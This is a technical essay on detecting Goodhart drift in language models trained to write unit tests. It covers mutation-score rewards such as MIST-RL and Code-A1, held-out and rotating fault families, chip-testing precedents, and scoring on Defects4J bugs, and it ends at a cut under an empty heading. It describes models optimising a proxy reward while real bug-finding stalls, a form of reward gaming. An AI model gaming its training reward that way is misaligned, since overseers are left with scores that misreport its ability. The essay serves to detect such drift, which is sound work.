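# Held-out and rotating fault sets for monitoring trained test generators

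## How test generators are rewarded for catching faults, and what drift means

A test generator is a language model trained or prompted to write unit tests for given code. A unit test is a short program that calls one function with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value, and a test suite is a collection of unit tests. Programmers use generated suites to find mistakes before they release code, and AI developers use them to grade code that other language models write. Real bugs with known fixes are scarce, so training usually relies on artificial faults, which a script can produce by the thousand. However, a model can get steadily better at catching artificial faults without getting better at catching the bugs that people write. Developers can use held-out fault sets, which are collections of faults not used in training, to notice when this happens.

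### Mutants, kills and the mutation score

The artificial faults come mostly from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to judge test suites. A mutation operator is a rule that makes one small change to a program, such as replacing `+` with `-`. The changed copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the correct program and fails on the mutant. A suite's mutation score is the share of a program's mutants that it kills.

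A function `can_vote(age)` returns `age >= 18`, and three mutants of it return `age < 18`, `age > 18` and `age >= 17`. A test that expects `can_vote(30)` to be true kills only the `age < 18` mutant, for a mutation score of 1/3. Adding a test at 18 kills `age > 18`, and adding one at 17 kills `age >= 17`, which brings the score to 3/3. A mutant that returns `age > 17` behaves exactly like the original for whole-number ages, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant.

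Coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, takes less computation to measure, but the single test at 30 already executes every line of `can_vote`. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives coverage no weight in its training reward, because a model could earn a coverage reward with checks such as "the result is not None", which run the code but verify almost nothing.

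Reinforcement learning uses a score of this kind to train a model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes the better answers more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, an answer counts as better if it scores above the group's average. If eight suites for one function average 0.4, a suite that scored 0.7 has an advantage of +0.3 and the update favours it. Real bugs influence the update only if they affect the score.

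### MIST-RL: a reward for newly killed mutants

In *MIST-RL* (March 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues wanted to stop test generators from padding their suites. They had an existing model, CodeRM-8B, write twenty tests for each problem in HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score. In their design, the generator writes one test at a time, and each test earns a positive reward only if it kills a mutant that all earlier tests missed.

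The mutants come from a script that parses a Python function and alters it with six families of operator.

| Family | Abbreviation | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | AOR | `+` becomes `-` |
| Relational | ROR | `<` becomes `<=`, `>=` or `!=` |
| Logical | LCR | `and` becomes `or` |
| Assignment | ASR | `+=` becomes `-=` |
| Constant | CRP | `n` becomes `n+1`, `n-1`, `-n`, 0 or 1; `True` becomes `False`; a string becomes empty |
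| Unary | UOI | `-x` becomes `+x` |

None of the six removes a statement, calls the wrong function or forgets a case, all of which people do.

To score test number t in a suite, the training program runs it on the correct code and then on the mutants still alive. Let Δ be the total weight of the mutants that this test is the first to kill, where mutants in more complicated code weigh more. The reward r for the test is then:

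- r = α·Q + β·Δ if the test passes on the correct code and Δ > 0. Q is a bonus for specific assertions, such as strict equality, with a cap so that the model cannot profit by stacking them up.
- r = −ρ if the test passes but Δ = 0, where ρ = ρ₀·exp(γ·t/K). A redundant test costs more the later it comes.
- r = a fixed penalty if the test fails on the correct code.

The suite's score is the sum of these rewards divided by the square root of the number of tests. Zhu and colleagues set α = 0.05, ρ₀ = 0.5, γ = 1 and K = 10. They give β as 3.0 in their list of coefficients but 1.0 in their algorithm, and they give the penalty on a failing test as both −1 and −10, so anyone repeating the work has to choose which values to use.

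With β = 3, equal weights of 1 and Q left out, the first test in the `can_vote` example, at 30, kills one mutant and adds 3 to the total. The second, at 40, kills nothing new and subtracts 0.61. The third, at 18, kills another mutant and adds 3. The suite scores 5.39/√3, or about 3.1. Without the test at 40, it would score 6/√2, or about 4.2.

Models respond to these reward terms largely as expected. When Zhu and colleagues removed the redundancy penalty, the average suite on HumanEval+ grew from 6.14 tests to 14.20. When they rewarded kills regardless of novelty, the mutation score fell from 74.03% to 65.1%.

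The reward can teach a model to write useful tests. In one exercise, a program must decide whether rotating a list can sort it. The correct solution tries every rotation from 1 upwards, but a mutant starts the loop at 2. CodeRM-8B's tests, including one with the list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], all miss the fault because none of them depends on the skipped rotation. The trained model wrote a test with [2, 1], which only the skipped rotation can sort. That test would also catch the same off-by-one error if a programmer made it, and the whole argument for training on mutants is that tests that catch them can also catch programmers' mistakes.

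It is less clear how far the overlap reaches. Training raised CodeRM-8B's mutation score on HumanEval+ from 45.53% to 74.03%. Zhu and colleagues also used the tests to pick the best of ten candidate programs written by another language model, where the faults were that model's own mistakes. The share of problems solved this way rose from 45.73% to 48.78%. The large gain on mutants thus came with a small gain on the other model's mistakes, though I would not read much into the ratio, because the two measures have different scales and even a perfect picker would have solved only 70.12% of the problems.

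Researchers have since applied rewards of this type to coding agents. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an adversary turns the agent's own bug fix into faulty variants. The agent's test earns credit for each variant on which an assertion fails, but none for a crash.

### Code-A1: a reward for breaking another model's programs

MIST-RL uses the same list of operators throughout training. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues), also from March 2026, uses no such list. It trains a coding model, which earns reward for passing tests, alongside a test model, which earns reward when the coding model's programs fail them. Both models start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in training), and the training faults are the mistakes the coding model makes.

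At the start of a training step, the coding model writes eight candidate programs for a programming question. The test model reads the question and one candidate, then writes five tests, each with a function call and its expected answer. The training program runs each call on a known correct solution and discards calls that crash or repeat an earlier one. If only the expected answer is wrong, the program corrects it and keeps the test, but the error still counts against the test model. The program then runs the remaining tests on the candidate.

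The reward has a validity term and an adversarial term. The validity term V is the fraction of the five tests that were sound as written. The adversarial term A depends on a store called the Mistake Book, which holds, for each question, tests that earlier candidates failed. If the book has entries for the question,

A = ½ · (P_old − P_new + 1),

where P_old is the candidate's pass rate on the stored tests and P_new its pass rate on the new ones. With no entries, A = 1 − P_new. The total is

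R = α·V + (1 − α)·A, with α = 0.5.

Suppose four of the five tests are sound and the fifth crashes, so V = 0.8. If the candidate passes half of the stored tests but only one of the four new ones, A = ½ · (0.5 − 0.25 + 1) = 0.625, and R is about 0.71.

Both reward terms are necessary. The product of the smallest model's test accuracy and mutation score was 3.94 with α = 0 and 7.14 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the test model settled on trivial tests that were correct but caught few faults.

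The faults change because the coding model changes during training. One question asks for all distinct triples of numbers with a given sum. The coding model's early program could return the same triple twice, yet it passed the human-written tests and the test model's first attempts. Later in training, the test model produced inputs with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the error. Once the coding model stops making a mistake, the stored tests for it drop out of the Mistake Book and tests for other mistakes replace them.

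This makes the reward hard to interpret as a measure of progress. A reward of 0.7 early in training and the same reward near the end come from different bugs in different programs. A flat curve could mean that the test model has stopped improving, or that it is improving while its opponent's errors become subtler. The same problem arises in other designs that train a test generator against a changing source of faults, including *ATGen*, where a code generator keeps producing harder bugs, and *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, an earlier related design in which a single model writes both the code and the tests. In CURE, a test that passes every correct solution earns reward in proportion to the number of wrong solutions it rejects.

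### Goodhart drift

Each of these rewards is a proxy for the ability to catch real bugs, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise. As optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, the true objective first rises too, but past some critical point it falls while the proxy keeps rising. The paper measures the damage as the drop in the true objective from its peak to its value under full optimisation. In experiments on small artificial environments, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards, such a drop appeared in 19.3% of cases. The figure does not carry over to language models, but it suggests that drift is common though not inevitable, which is a reason to measure it case by case.

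A test generator shows Goodhart drift when its score on the training faults (those it is rewarded for catching) keeps rising from checkpoint to checkpoint while its ability to catch real bugs stalls or falls. This definition is broader than the one Karwowski and colleagues use because it includes stalls. A developer watching only the training score would mistake a stall for progress.

A reward like MIST-RL's could produce drift. For example, suppose a function returns the highest score in a list by sorting a copy and taking the last element. A programmer might sort the original list instead, which returns the right answer but reorders the caller's data. The test that catches this bug checks that the list is unchanged afterwards. No mutant from the six families reorders the caller's list, so a test that checks only this kills no mutants and earns the model −ρ. Training therefore replaces such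 tests with more tests of constants and comparisons. The mutation score goes up, but the suite misses a kind of bug that the untrained model might sometimes have caught.

The MIST-RL and Code-A1 papers don't show whether this happens in practice, because neither tracks the detection of human-written bugs during training. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and found that papers often report final performance with too little evidence about the quality of the reward. They recommend watching for "reward-accuracy decoupling" during training, which is another term for drift.

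### Held-out programs and held-out faults

Researchers commonly test on programs they left out of training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, trains a model to find bugs or declare a program correct. It makes mutants of short Python problems by swapping operators, shifting constants by one and dropping conditions. It trains on 545 problems and evaluates on 337 mutants from 181 others. The paper calls the mutants "real bugs" because each fails at least one hidden test, but the same rules produced the training and evaluation faults. Huang and colleagues also removed every evaluation task from their training data, but four of their five benchmarks use mutants from cosmic-ray, the same tool that supplied the training faults. The fifth uses wrong answers that people submitted to programming contests instead.

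A split by program detects a model that has merely memorised good tests for particular functions, because its score will collapse on functions it has never seen. The split can miss drift, which is a failure to generalise to new kinds of fault. A model that has learned the operator list can apply it to any function. It tests one above and one below each constant, tests the boundary of each comparison, and kills the mutants there just as it did in training. Its score on new programs therefore rises along with its training score, whether or not it has become any better at catching other faults.

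The fault set can matter even when the programs stay fixed. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of the same hardware designs missed 28 of 504 bugs written by language models, but only 9 of 504 mutants.

A monitor needs both programs and faults that were kept out of training. If it used new faults in old programs, the score would overstate the model's ability, because a model that has trained on a function may have memorised inputs that exercise it thoroughly, and those inputs will catch some unfamiliar faults too.

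The Code-A1 evaluation has both. Wang and colleagues trained their test models on another model's mistakes, then scored them on mutants of functions from a separate benchmark. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the mutation score with five tests rose from 42.55% to 49.56%, and the share of correct tests rose from 20.93% to 30.86%. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the mutation score rose from 51.25% to 53.14%, and the share of correct tests rose from 28.73% to 37.15%. The models improved mostly at writing tests with the right expected answer and rather little at catching unfamiliar kinds of faults, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

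Strictly held-out faults are used only for measurement, never for reward, data selection or choosing which model to keep. Developers can withhold some kinds of artificial fault, for instance by rewarding the generator for killing arithmetic and relational mutants and measuring it on logical ones. Such faults are easy to produce in large numbers, but they are still machine-made. Human-written bugs, such as those in Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from open-source Java projects, are much closer to what the generator is meant to catch, but there are fewer of them and their fixes may have been in the language model's pretraining data. Any fixed set also becomes less useful as developers consult it and its contents spread, so a third option is to replace the set periodically with new faults, though this makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

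## Withholding kinds of artificial fault from the reward

Held-out mutants can come from the same tool as the training faults, but they give a useful warning only if killing them requires tests other than those the reward already encourages.

### Leaving one family out

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the mutation operators into families, keeping operators that make similar changes together.
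2. Train the generator with reward for killing mutants from every family but one. Keep the withheld family out of data selection too. For instance, a script that drops functions on which the generator already kills every mutant should ignore the withheld ones.
3. At each checkpoint, run the generator on programs outside the training data. Compute one mutation score for the rewarded families and another for the withheld family.
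4. Return to the starting checkpoint and train again with a different family withheld.

A run that rewards every family serves as the baseline. Suppose a generator kills 50% of logical mutants before training, 70% after training with those mutants rewarded, and 55% after training with them withheld. Three quarters of the gain depended on direct reward, which suggests that the generator mostly learned to kill logical mutants rather than to find faults in general. Withholding each of the six families in Zhu and colleagues' list in turn, plus running the baseline, takes seven training runs. If that is too many, a developer could rotate families on a smaller model and withhold just one from the main run.

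Withholding a family also removes some of the reward, and the amount varies widely because an operator makes mutants only where the code contains something for it to change. For this reason, five operator-based types of mutant together supply only about 25% of all mutants in *EvoOtter* (2026), which describes a generator of tests that reproduce reported bugs. If withholding leaves a function with no mutants, suites for that function can differ only in whether their tests pass, and the model learns nothing from it about catching faults.

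In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used a tool to put faults into programs for graphics processors, and kept the faults that at least one valid input exposes. Of the 7,362 faults they sorted by family, five arithmetic rules produced 3,349, while 27 rules for numerical precision produced 271. Withholding arithmetic faults would remove 45% of the faults from a reward based on these faults, and withholding precision faults would remove less than 4%.

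The benchmark's official check, which runs each program on a few random inputs, missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 78.6% of the precision faults. A developer who measured it on arithmetic faults alone would think it excellent. Developers can't tell which kinds of fault a check will miss most often until they measure it, which is why the kinds are rotated.

Splitting the faults at random is a much weaker test than withholding whole kinds of fault. Du and colleagues also chose two inputs per problem to kill as many faults as possible, and these inputs killed 98.0%. When they chose the inputs using half of each problem's faults and tested them on the other half, the inputs still killed 94.8%. The same rules had produced the faults in both halves, so inputs chosen for one half also killed most of the faults in the other.

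### A worked example

The following function computes a delivery charge. Parcels over 20 kilograms pay a surcharge of 10, and express delivery doubles the total.

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    cost = 5 + 2 * weight
    if weight > 20:
        cost += 10
    if express:
        cost = 2 * cost
    return cost
```

Suppose the reward covers every family in Zhu and colleagues' list except assignment, whose only mutant here changes `+=` to `-=`. The code contains nothing for the logical and unary mutation operators to change. The other rewarded families produce 29 distinct mutants by changing each `+` to `-` and each `*` to `/`, replacing `>` with `>=`, `<=` or `!=`, and altering the five constants.

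The generator writes four tests: (1, False) = 7, (20, False) = 45, (21, False) = 57 and (1, True) = 14. The table shows the outputs of the correct function, five of the rewarded mutants, the withheld mutant and a human-like bug. A bold figure differs from the correct answer, so a test with that input catches the fault. The last column is a test that the generator did not write.

| Version | (1, False) | (20, False) | (21, False) | (1, True) | (21, True), not written |
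|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 7 | 45 | 57 | 14 | 114 |
| Rewarded: `5 - 2 * weight` | **3** | **−35** | **−27** | **6** | **−54** |
| Rewarded: `weight >= 20` | 7 | **55** | 57 | 14 | 114 |
| Rewarded: `weight > 21` | 7 | 45 | **47** | 14 | **94** |
| Rewarded: `cost += 11` | 7 | 45 | **58** | 14 | **116** |
| Rewarded: `3 * cost` | 7 | 45 | 57 | **21** | **171** |
| Withheld: `cost -= 10` | 7 | 45 | **37** | 14 | **74** |
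| Bug: doubles before adding 10 | 7 | 45 | 57 | 14 | **104** |

The four tests kill all 29 rewarded mutants and the withheld one, so both scores are perfect. They miss the bug because it causes a wrong answer only when a parcel is both heavy and express.

The withheld mutant could never have given a warning. Both it and the rewarded mutant `cost += 11` return the wrong charge for exactly the weights above 20, so any suite that kills one also kills the other. Changing `+=` to `-=` replaces addition with subtraction, so step 1 should have put the withheld mutant in the arithmetic family. It would have been better to withhold an operator that swaps neighbouring statements, since that could have produced this bug.

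The reward does not steer the generator towards the missing test either. Once the suite has the other four tests, a test at (21, True) kills no new mutants, and Zhu and colleagues' reward would subtract 0.82 for it. A different suite, with (1, False), (20, False) and (21, True), does catch the bug. It also kills all 30 mutants, so neither mutation score distinguishes it from the first suite. Their reward happens to favour it because it is shorter.

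### Why a few operators stand in for most others

Mutation operators often overlap in this way. Running thousands of mutants is slow, so from the early 1990s software engineers used this overlap to look for small sets of operators that could replace the full list, an approach called selective mutation.

In *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators* (1996), Offutt, Lee and colleagues in effect ran a leave-one-family-out experiment on ten short Fortran programs. Their tool had 22 mutation operators in three groups, which replaced a variable or constant, changed an expression, or changed a whole statement. For each pair of groups, they built test suites that killed every killable mutant from that pair, then ran the suites on the mutants from all three groups. The average mutation score was 99.5% without the replacement group, 97.3% without the expression group and almost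 100% without the statement group. Suites built from the five expression operators alone still scored 99.5%, with 78% fewer mutants to run.

These scores include the mutants that the suites were built to kill, so they understate the loss on the withheld mutants. For a program that finds the median of three integers, leaving out the expression group lowered the score to 80.7%, but the paper's counts imply that the suites killed only about 70% of the expression mutants.

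The result reduces the work of testing a program, because five operators are nearly as effective as 22, but it makes a withheld family less useful for monitoring. The five are arithmetic, relational and logical replacement, unary insertion and absolute-value insertion, and MIST-RL has families with the first four names. A generator that learns to kill mutants from those families will probably also kill most mutants from other traditional operators. Its score on a withheld family then rises with its training score, whether or not it is getting better at catching real bugs. Of the three groups, the expression group seems the most informative to withhold, but removing it would also weaken the reward the most.

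Later work challenged how well a few operators represent the rest. In *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016) argued that redundant mutants inflate the scores. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. Dominator mutants are the ones no other mutant subsumes, and a suite that kills one from each group of identically behaving dominators kills every killable mutant. Seven small C programs had an average of about 4,850 mutants each, but killing about 41 dominators was enough to kill all the killable ones. Suites built from close equivalents of Offutt's operators scored above 90% on all killable mutants, but between 63% and 79% on the dominators.

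Kurtz and colleagues then tried nearly 490,000 combinations of up to four operators and found none that did well on every program. A random 5% of the mutants did about as well as Offutt's operators.

This criticism is encouraging for monitoring because it means that a withheld family can contain hard mutants that the by-product kills miss. A developer can find them by running a large and varied pool of tests (Kurtz and colleagues used 512 per program) and discarding every withheld mutant that always dies along with some rewarded one. In the shipping example no mutants remain, which is the correct result because the assignment family adds no information there.

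The remaining mutants should also cover the whole program. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026) studied models that rank mutants by predicted usefulness. Across 1,692 small C programs, keeping only the top-ranked few per cent left the faulty line without any mutant about half the time. The paper's remedy is to take the best mutant from each line before taking a second from any. This would work equally well for a held-out set.

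### Faults further from the rewarded ones

One way to create faults that differ from the rewarded ones is to apply several of the rewarded operators at once. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes an argument that these higher-order mutants simulate real faults better, but also that their number grows very quickly. The 29 shipping mutants already allow several hundred pairs. Combined changes can also hide each other. Replacing `5 + 2 * weight` with `6 + 1 * weight` leaves the charge for one kilogram at 7, so a test at that weight misses the pair, although it catches each change alone. The test at 20 kilograms still catches the pair.

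A long-standing hypothesis holds that tests strong enough to kill simple mutants tend to kill complex ones too. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites it as a reason to doubt whether higher-order mutants are worth the effort. Mutants with two changes may even be easier to detect than mutants with one. In *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026), the median detection rate was 11.5% for mutants with two changes and 5.2% for those with one. Quantum circuits differ greatly from Python functions, but the result doesn't support the idea that combining mutation operators already used in the reward makes a demanding held-out set.

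Language models can write faults that no operator list contains. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written and rule-based mutants on 851 real Java bugs. Tests that expose the real bug also detected model-written mutants for 76.5% of the bugs, compared with 44.2% for rule-based mutants. Model-written mutants were also more varied. Those from the models with the most varied output introduced 49 kinds of code element that the original code lacked, while those from Major, a rule-based tool, introduced two. However, only 76.4% of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 97.6% of Major's, and 7.8% of GPT-4o's were duplicates, so a developer has to generate more mutants than the set needs and filter out the unusable ones.

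Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, went further and trained models on 13,760 mutants that the tests for real bugs also kill. On a larger set of bugs, the detection rate rose to 92.6%, against 57.9% for the earlier prompting method. One of their mutants uses the number of columns in a chart's data where the program needs the number of rows, a mistake that a programmer could easily make but that none of MIST-RL's operators can produce. The method also gives the model similar examples from a store of 130,000 past bugs and fixes. If the generator will also be scored on human-written bugs, those bugs must not be in the store, or the two measurements will not be independent.

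Model-written faults stop being held out as soon as someone uses them to improve the tests. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the test suites killed 550 of 567 faults that the developers had drafted with a language model's help. The paper describes this 97% as an upper bound on the detection rate for new bugs, because the developers had used the same faults to find and repair weak tests.

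A more aggressive method is to show the language model some tests and ask for a fault that passes them. Kiele, Saad and colleagues did this for the 164 problems in HumanEval in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (September 2026). A faulty program counted as a success if it passed the few tests supplied with the problem but failed a much larger hidden suite. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 87.8% of problems. The same model succeeded on 12.2% when it was not shown the supplied tests, and only 4.4% of the mutants from a rule-based tool met the standard. Allowing up to two further attempts with feedback raised the best result to 99.4%.

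The doubling bug would satisfy such a prompt, given the four shipping tests. A developer could take suites that kill every rewarded mutant, have a model write faults that those suites miss, and see whether later checkpoints catch them. The suites should come from outside the training run, because a checkpoint that supplied them would score close to zero on the new faults by construction, and any later checkpoint with slightly different tests would appear to have improved. The faults are not especially subtle. Kiele and colleagues found no clear difference between methods in the share of hidden tests that caught a successful mutant, so the advantage comes from targeting gaps in the suites.

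Wrong programs from a model outside the training loop are further still from the operators, since the model wasn't asked to produce faults. The developer has the model attempt held-out problems and keeps the attempts that fail a strong test suite. This suits designs like Code-A1, where the training faults are one coding model's mistakes, provided the outside model is different enough to make other mistakes. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses a related source, wrong fixes for known bugs. GPT-5-mini wrote some of them as ordinary repair attempts and others under instructions to fail in a particular way, such as suppressing the error that a test looks for. A developer could treat the fixes written under each instruction as a family and withhold one family at a time, as with operators.

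The filter limits such a set to wrong programs that existing tests expose. Kiele and colleagues examined 65 of Gemini's faulty programs that passed even the large hidden suites. One author judged 49 of them to be genuine faults, 9 to be equivalent to the original and 7 to be ambiguous. A set that relies on those suites would leave out all 49, which are probably among the hardest to catch.

### The precedent in chip testing

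Chip makers had the same problem long before anyone trained a test generator. A factory applies patterns of 0s and 1s to each chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Software usually generates the patterns to detect "stuck-at" faults, in which one wire behaves as if fixed at 0 or 1. Many real defects, such as an accidental connection between two wires, behave differently, and the patterns detect them only by chance.

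Wang, Mercer and colleagues (1995), in *On the decline of testing efficiency as fault coverage approaches 100*, found in experiments on a standard set of benchmark circuits that the probability of detecting untargeted defects dropped rapidly as coverage of the targeted faults approached 100%.

*Modeling Defective Part Level Due to Static and Dynamic Defects* (Dworak, 2004) explains why test patterns that target stuck-at faults can miss other defects. To detect a wire stuck at 1, a pattern must set the wire to 0 and carry its value to an output. The inputs not needed for this take random values. If the wire is also accidentally connected to a second wire, the pattern reveals that defect only when the second wire happens to carry a 1. Early patterns catch the easy defects by chance. Later patterns target the few stuck-at faults that remain, which biases them towards those faults at the expense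 of other defects.

Dworak measured the decline with "surrogates", simulated faults that the pattern generator never targets. They serve as held-out faults, and the main requirement is that detecting them takes something different from detecting the targets. The change from `+=` to `-=` doesn't meet this requirement. In seven circuits, the chance that observing a wire once more would catch a new surrogate halved roughly every two to five observations. The parallel with training is loose, since this decline occurs as one set of tests grows, not as a model learns. Still, the decline suggests that gains on withheld faults will shrink as the training score approaches its maximum.

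A high score on one fault type can guarantee very little about another, as an extreme example shows. *On the Relationship between Stuck-At Fault Coverage and Transition fault Coverage* (Schat, 2009) describes a circuit with nearly 100% stuck-at coverage but 0% coverage of transition faults, in which a wire changes value too slowly. Detecting a slow wire takes two clock cycles, and one badly designed component in the circuit scrambles every result in the second cycle. Schat built the circuit as an illustration and notes that nobody would design one like it on purpose. The paper also proves that if stuck-at coverage is exactly 100%, patterns exist that detect every transition fault that matters in normal use. Engineers would still have to generate those patterns, so they would still need to measure transition coverage separately.

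Dworak's remedy is to observe each wire many times while the other inputs vary. In an earlier experiment cited in the dissertation, test patterns run at normal operating speed caught every defective chip once they detected each stuck-at fault at least 15 times. Rewarding only the first kill of each mutant discourages this kind of repetition. In the shipping example, the test at (21, True) kills `cost += 11` a second time, with express delivery on, and is the only test in the table that finds the bug.

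## Scoring a test generator on bugs that people wrote

A developer needs to run a test generator's tests on human-written bugs as well as on withheld mutants. The usual starting point is Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs whose format makes scoring simple.

### What a Defects4J entry contains

Each entry in Defects4J records one bug from a project's history. It includes the whole project with the bug, the same project with the bug fixed, and at least one test by a project developer that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The curators remove unrelated edits by hand, so the two versions differ only in the repair. The original paper describes 357 bugs from five projects, and version 3.0 has 854 bugs from 17 projects.

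Lang-14 is a bug in Apache Commons Lang, a library of general-purpose Java functions. The function `StringUtils.equals` should return true when two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java has several types for text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, which holds text that a program is still assembling. The two versions of the function end differently:

```java
// Buggy version
return cs1.equals(cs2);

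// Fixed version
if (cs1 instanceof String && cs2 instanceof String)
    return cs1.equals(cs2);                      // both are Strings
return CharSequenceUtils.regionMatches(...);     // compares characters
```

Java's built-in `equals` returns true for a `String` only if the other object is also a `String`, so the buggy version returns false for "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc".

### The scoring procedure

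Scoring one bug takes five steps:

1. Run the revealing tests on both versions to confirm that the entry works on the machine.
2. Give the generator the code of the affected function, from one of the two versions, and collect the tests it writes.
3. Discard tests that do not compile against both versions.
4. Run the remaining tests several times on the fixed version and discard any whose result changes.
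5. Run them on the buggy version. The generator has detected the bug if at least one test passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one.

The detection rate is the share of bugs detected. Defects4J comes with a script, `run_bug_detection`, that calculates it for generated suites.

Each test can have one of four outcomes. The table's names for them come from *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026).

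| Fixed version | Buggy version | Name | Example for Lang-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Effective | Expects "abc" to equal a `StringBuilder` with "abc" |
| Passes | Passes | True negative | Expects "abc" to equal "abc" |
| Fails | Passes | Misguided | Expects "abc" to differ from a `StringBuilder` with "abc" |
| Fails | Fails | False positive | Expects "abc" to equal "ABC" |

Step 3 requires tests to compile on both versions because a fix sometimes adds a new method. A test that calls the new method cannot compile on the buggy version, but that failure doesn't show that the test detected the bug. A crash while the test is running can be a real detection. *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) collected 199 bugs and found that 7.33% of the test failures on the buggy versions were null-pointer exceptions, which occur when a program tries to use an object that does not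 exist. If scorers counted only failed assertions, as the reward in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* does, they would miss some real detections.

Unstable tests can produce detections by chance. Suppose a test fails at random one time in twenty, on either version. It has a 77% chance of passing all five trial runs, the number that Silva and colleagues used to check their bugs. If it passes, it still has a 5% chance of failing on the buggy version and counting as a detection. More trial runs help, but repeating only the apparent detections, several times on each version, takes less computing because most tests detect nothing.

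The list of bugs should also stay the same across checkpoints, and a bug for which no test compiles should count as missed. If a developer drops such bugs, a checkpoint that learns to write compilable tests for difficult classes will also be scored on the difficult bugs in those classes, and its detection rate may fall as it improves.

### Reading the fixed code or the buggy code

If the generator reads the fixed code in step 2, the score measures how well its tests protect working code, with the buggy version standing in for a careless future edit. If it reads the buggy code, the score measures whether its tests find a bug that is already present.

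Protecting working code is easier, because the fixed code often contains a clue to the test that matters. In Lang-14, the `instanceof` line shows that mixed types need separate handling. Changing `&&` to `||` in that line creates a mutant that gives the same wrong answer as the bug for "abc" and the `StringBuilder`, so a reward for killing mutants would favour the test that reveals the bug. The buggy code has no such line to read or mutate. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model the buggy function, it wrote a test that expects "abc" and the `StringBuilder` to be unequal. That test asserts the faulty behaviour, so it would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

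Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, compared the two settings on eleven models. They first used short programming exercises, where the bugs were language models' mistakes and the prompt also described the task. The tests caught 47.4% of the bugs when the models read correct code and 38.1% when they read incorrect code. They then used human-written bugs from two Python collections, BugsInPy and SWE-bench, and left the description out of the prompt. The tests caught 13.5% of these bugs when the models read correct code and 7.1% when they read incorrect code.

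The second pair of figures depends heavily on the scoring rule, which gives a suite credit only when every test in it is correct. When the researchers gave credit for any correct test that caught the bug, the rates were 35.3% and 31.0%, a much smaller gap. The strict rule suits a programmer who has no fixed version and would have to investigate every false alarm. The lenient rule is closer to step 5, and a developer who uses it should report the share of wrong tests alongside the detection rate.

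Both pairs of rates also cover only 41 tasks. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks and kept those for which the models had produced at least one correct test. Measured over all 993, the 13.5% rate would be about 0.6%. The models date from 2024 or earlier and struggled with the length of the code, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current models.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Defects4J with eleven models from 2025, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the models read fixed code, an average of 8.51% of their tests were effective, meaning they exposed the bug, and 0.46% were misguided, meaning they asserted the buggy behavior. When the models read buggy code, only 2.98% were effective and 3.84% were misguided. Zhao and colleagues also found that about 94% of the tests that pass on the buggy code pass on the fixed code too, so most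 of them are valid tests of other behavior. Huang and colleagues had counted all such tests as signs that the model was misled.

One of the two scores can improve while the other gets worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 293 effective tests from fixed code with reasoning on, and 279 with it off. When it worked from buggy code, turning reasoning on lowered the number of effective tests from 140 to 99 and the number of functions in which it caught the bug from 51 to 38. Across all the models, those that wrote the largest number of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the largest number of misguided tests from buggy code. A likely reason is that a model that follows code closely also follows the code's mistakes.

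Training could have the same effect. A generator that always reads correct code and earns reward for killing mutants of it may learn to assume that whatever code it sees is correct, which would raise its fixed-code score and lower its buggy-code score. A developer who measured only the fixed-code score would miss the drop. Code-A1's test model reads programs that may be wrong, so the buggy-code setting is the closer match for it, preferably with a description of the intended behaviour.

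The rest of the prompt affects the score too. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested detected the bug in an average of 45 out of 318 functions when given the buggy code. The average rose to 55 when the researchers removed the function's body and left only its signature and the surrounding class. It rose to 73 when they replaced the body with a description that a model had inferred from the buggy code, but was only 52 when they provided both the description and the code. A change of prompt between checkpoints could therefore be mistaken for a large gain or loss from training.

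If the aim is to measure how well a model finds bugs, the prompt must also leave out the fix. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, report that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of 29 bugs from BugsInPy, while the projects' existing tests caught five. The model's prompts could draw on the bug description and the patch. This is realistic for a programmer who has just fixed a bug and wants a test to catch it if it returns, but it measures how well a model writes tests for known bugs rather than how well it finds unknown ones.

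### From 854 bugs to 318 methods

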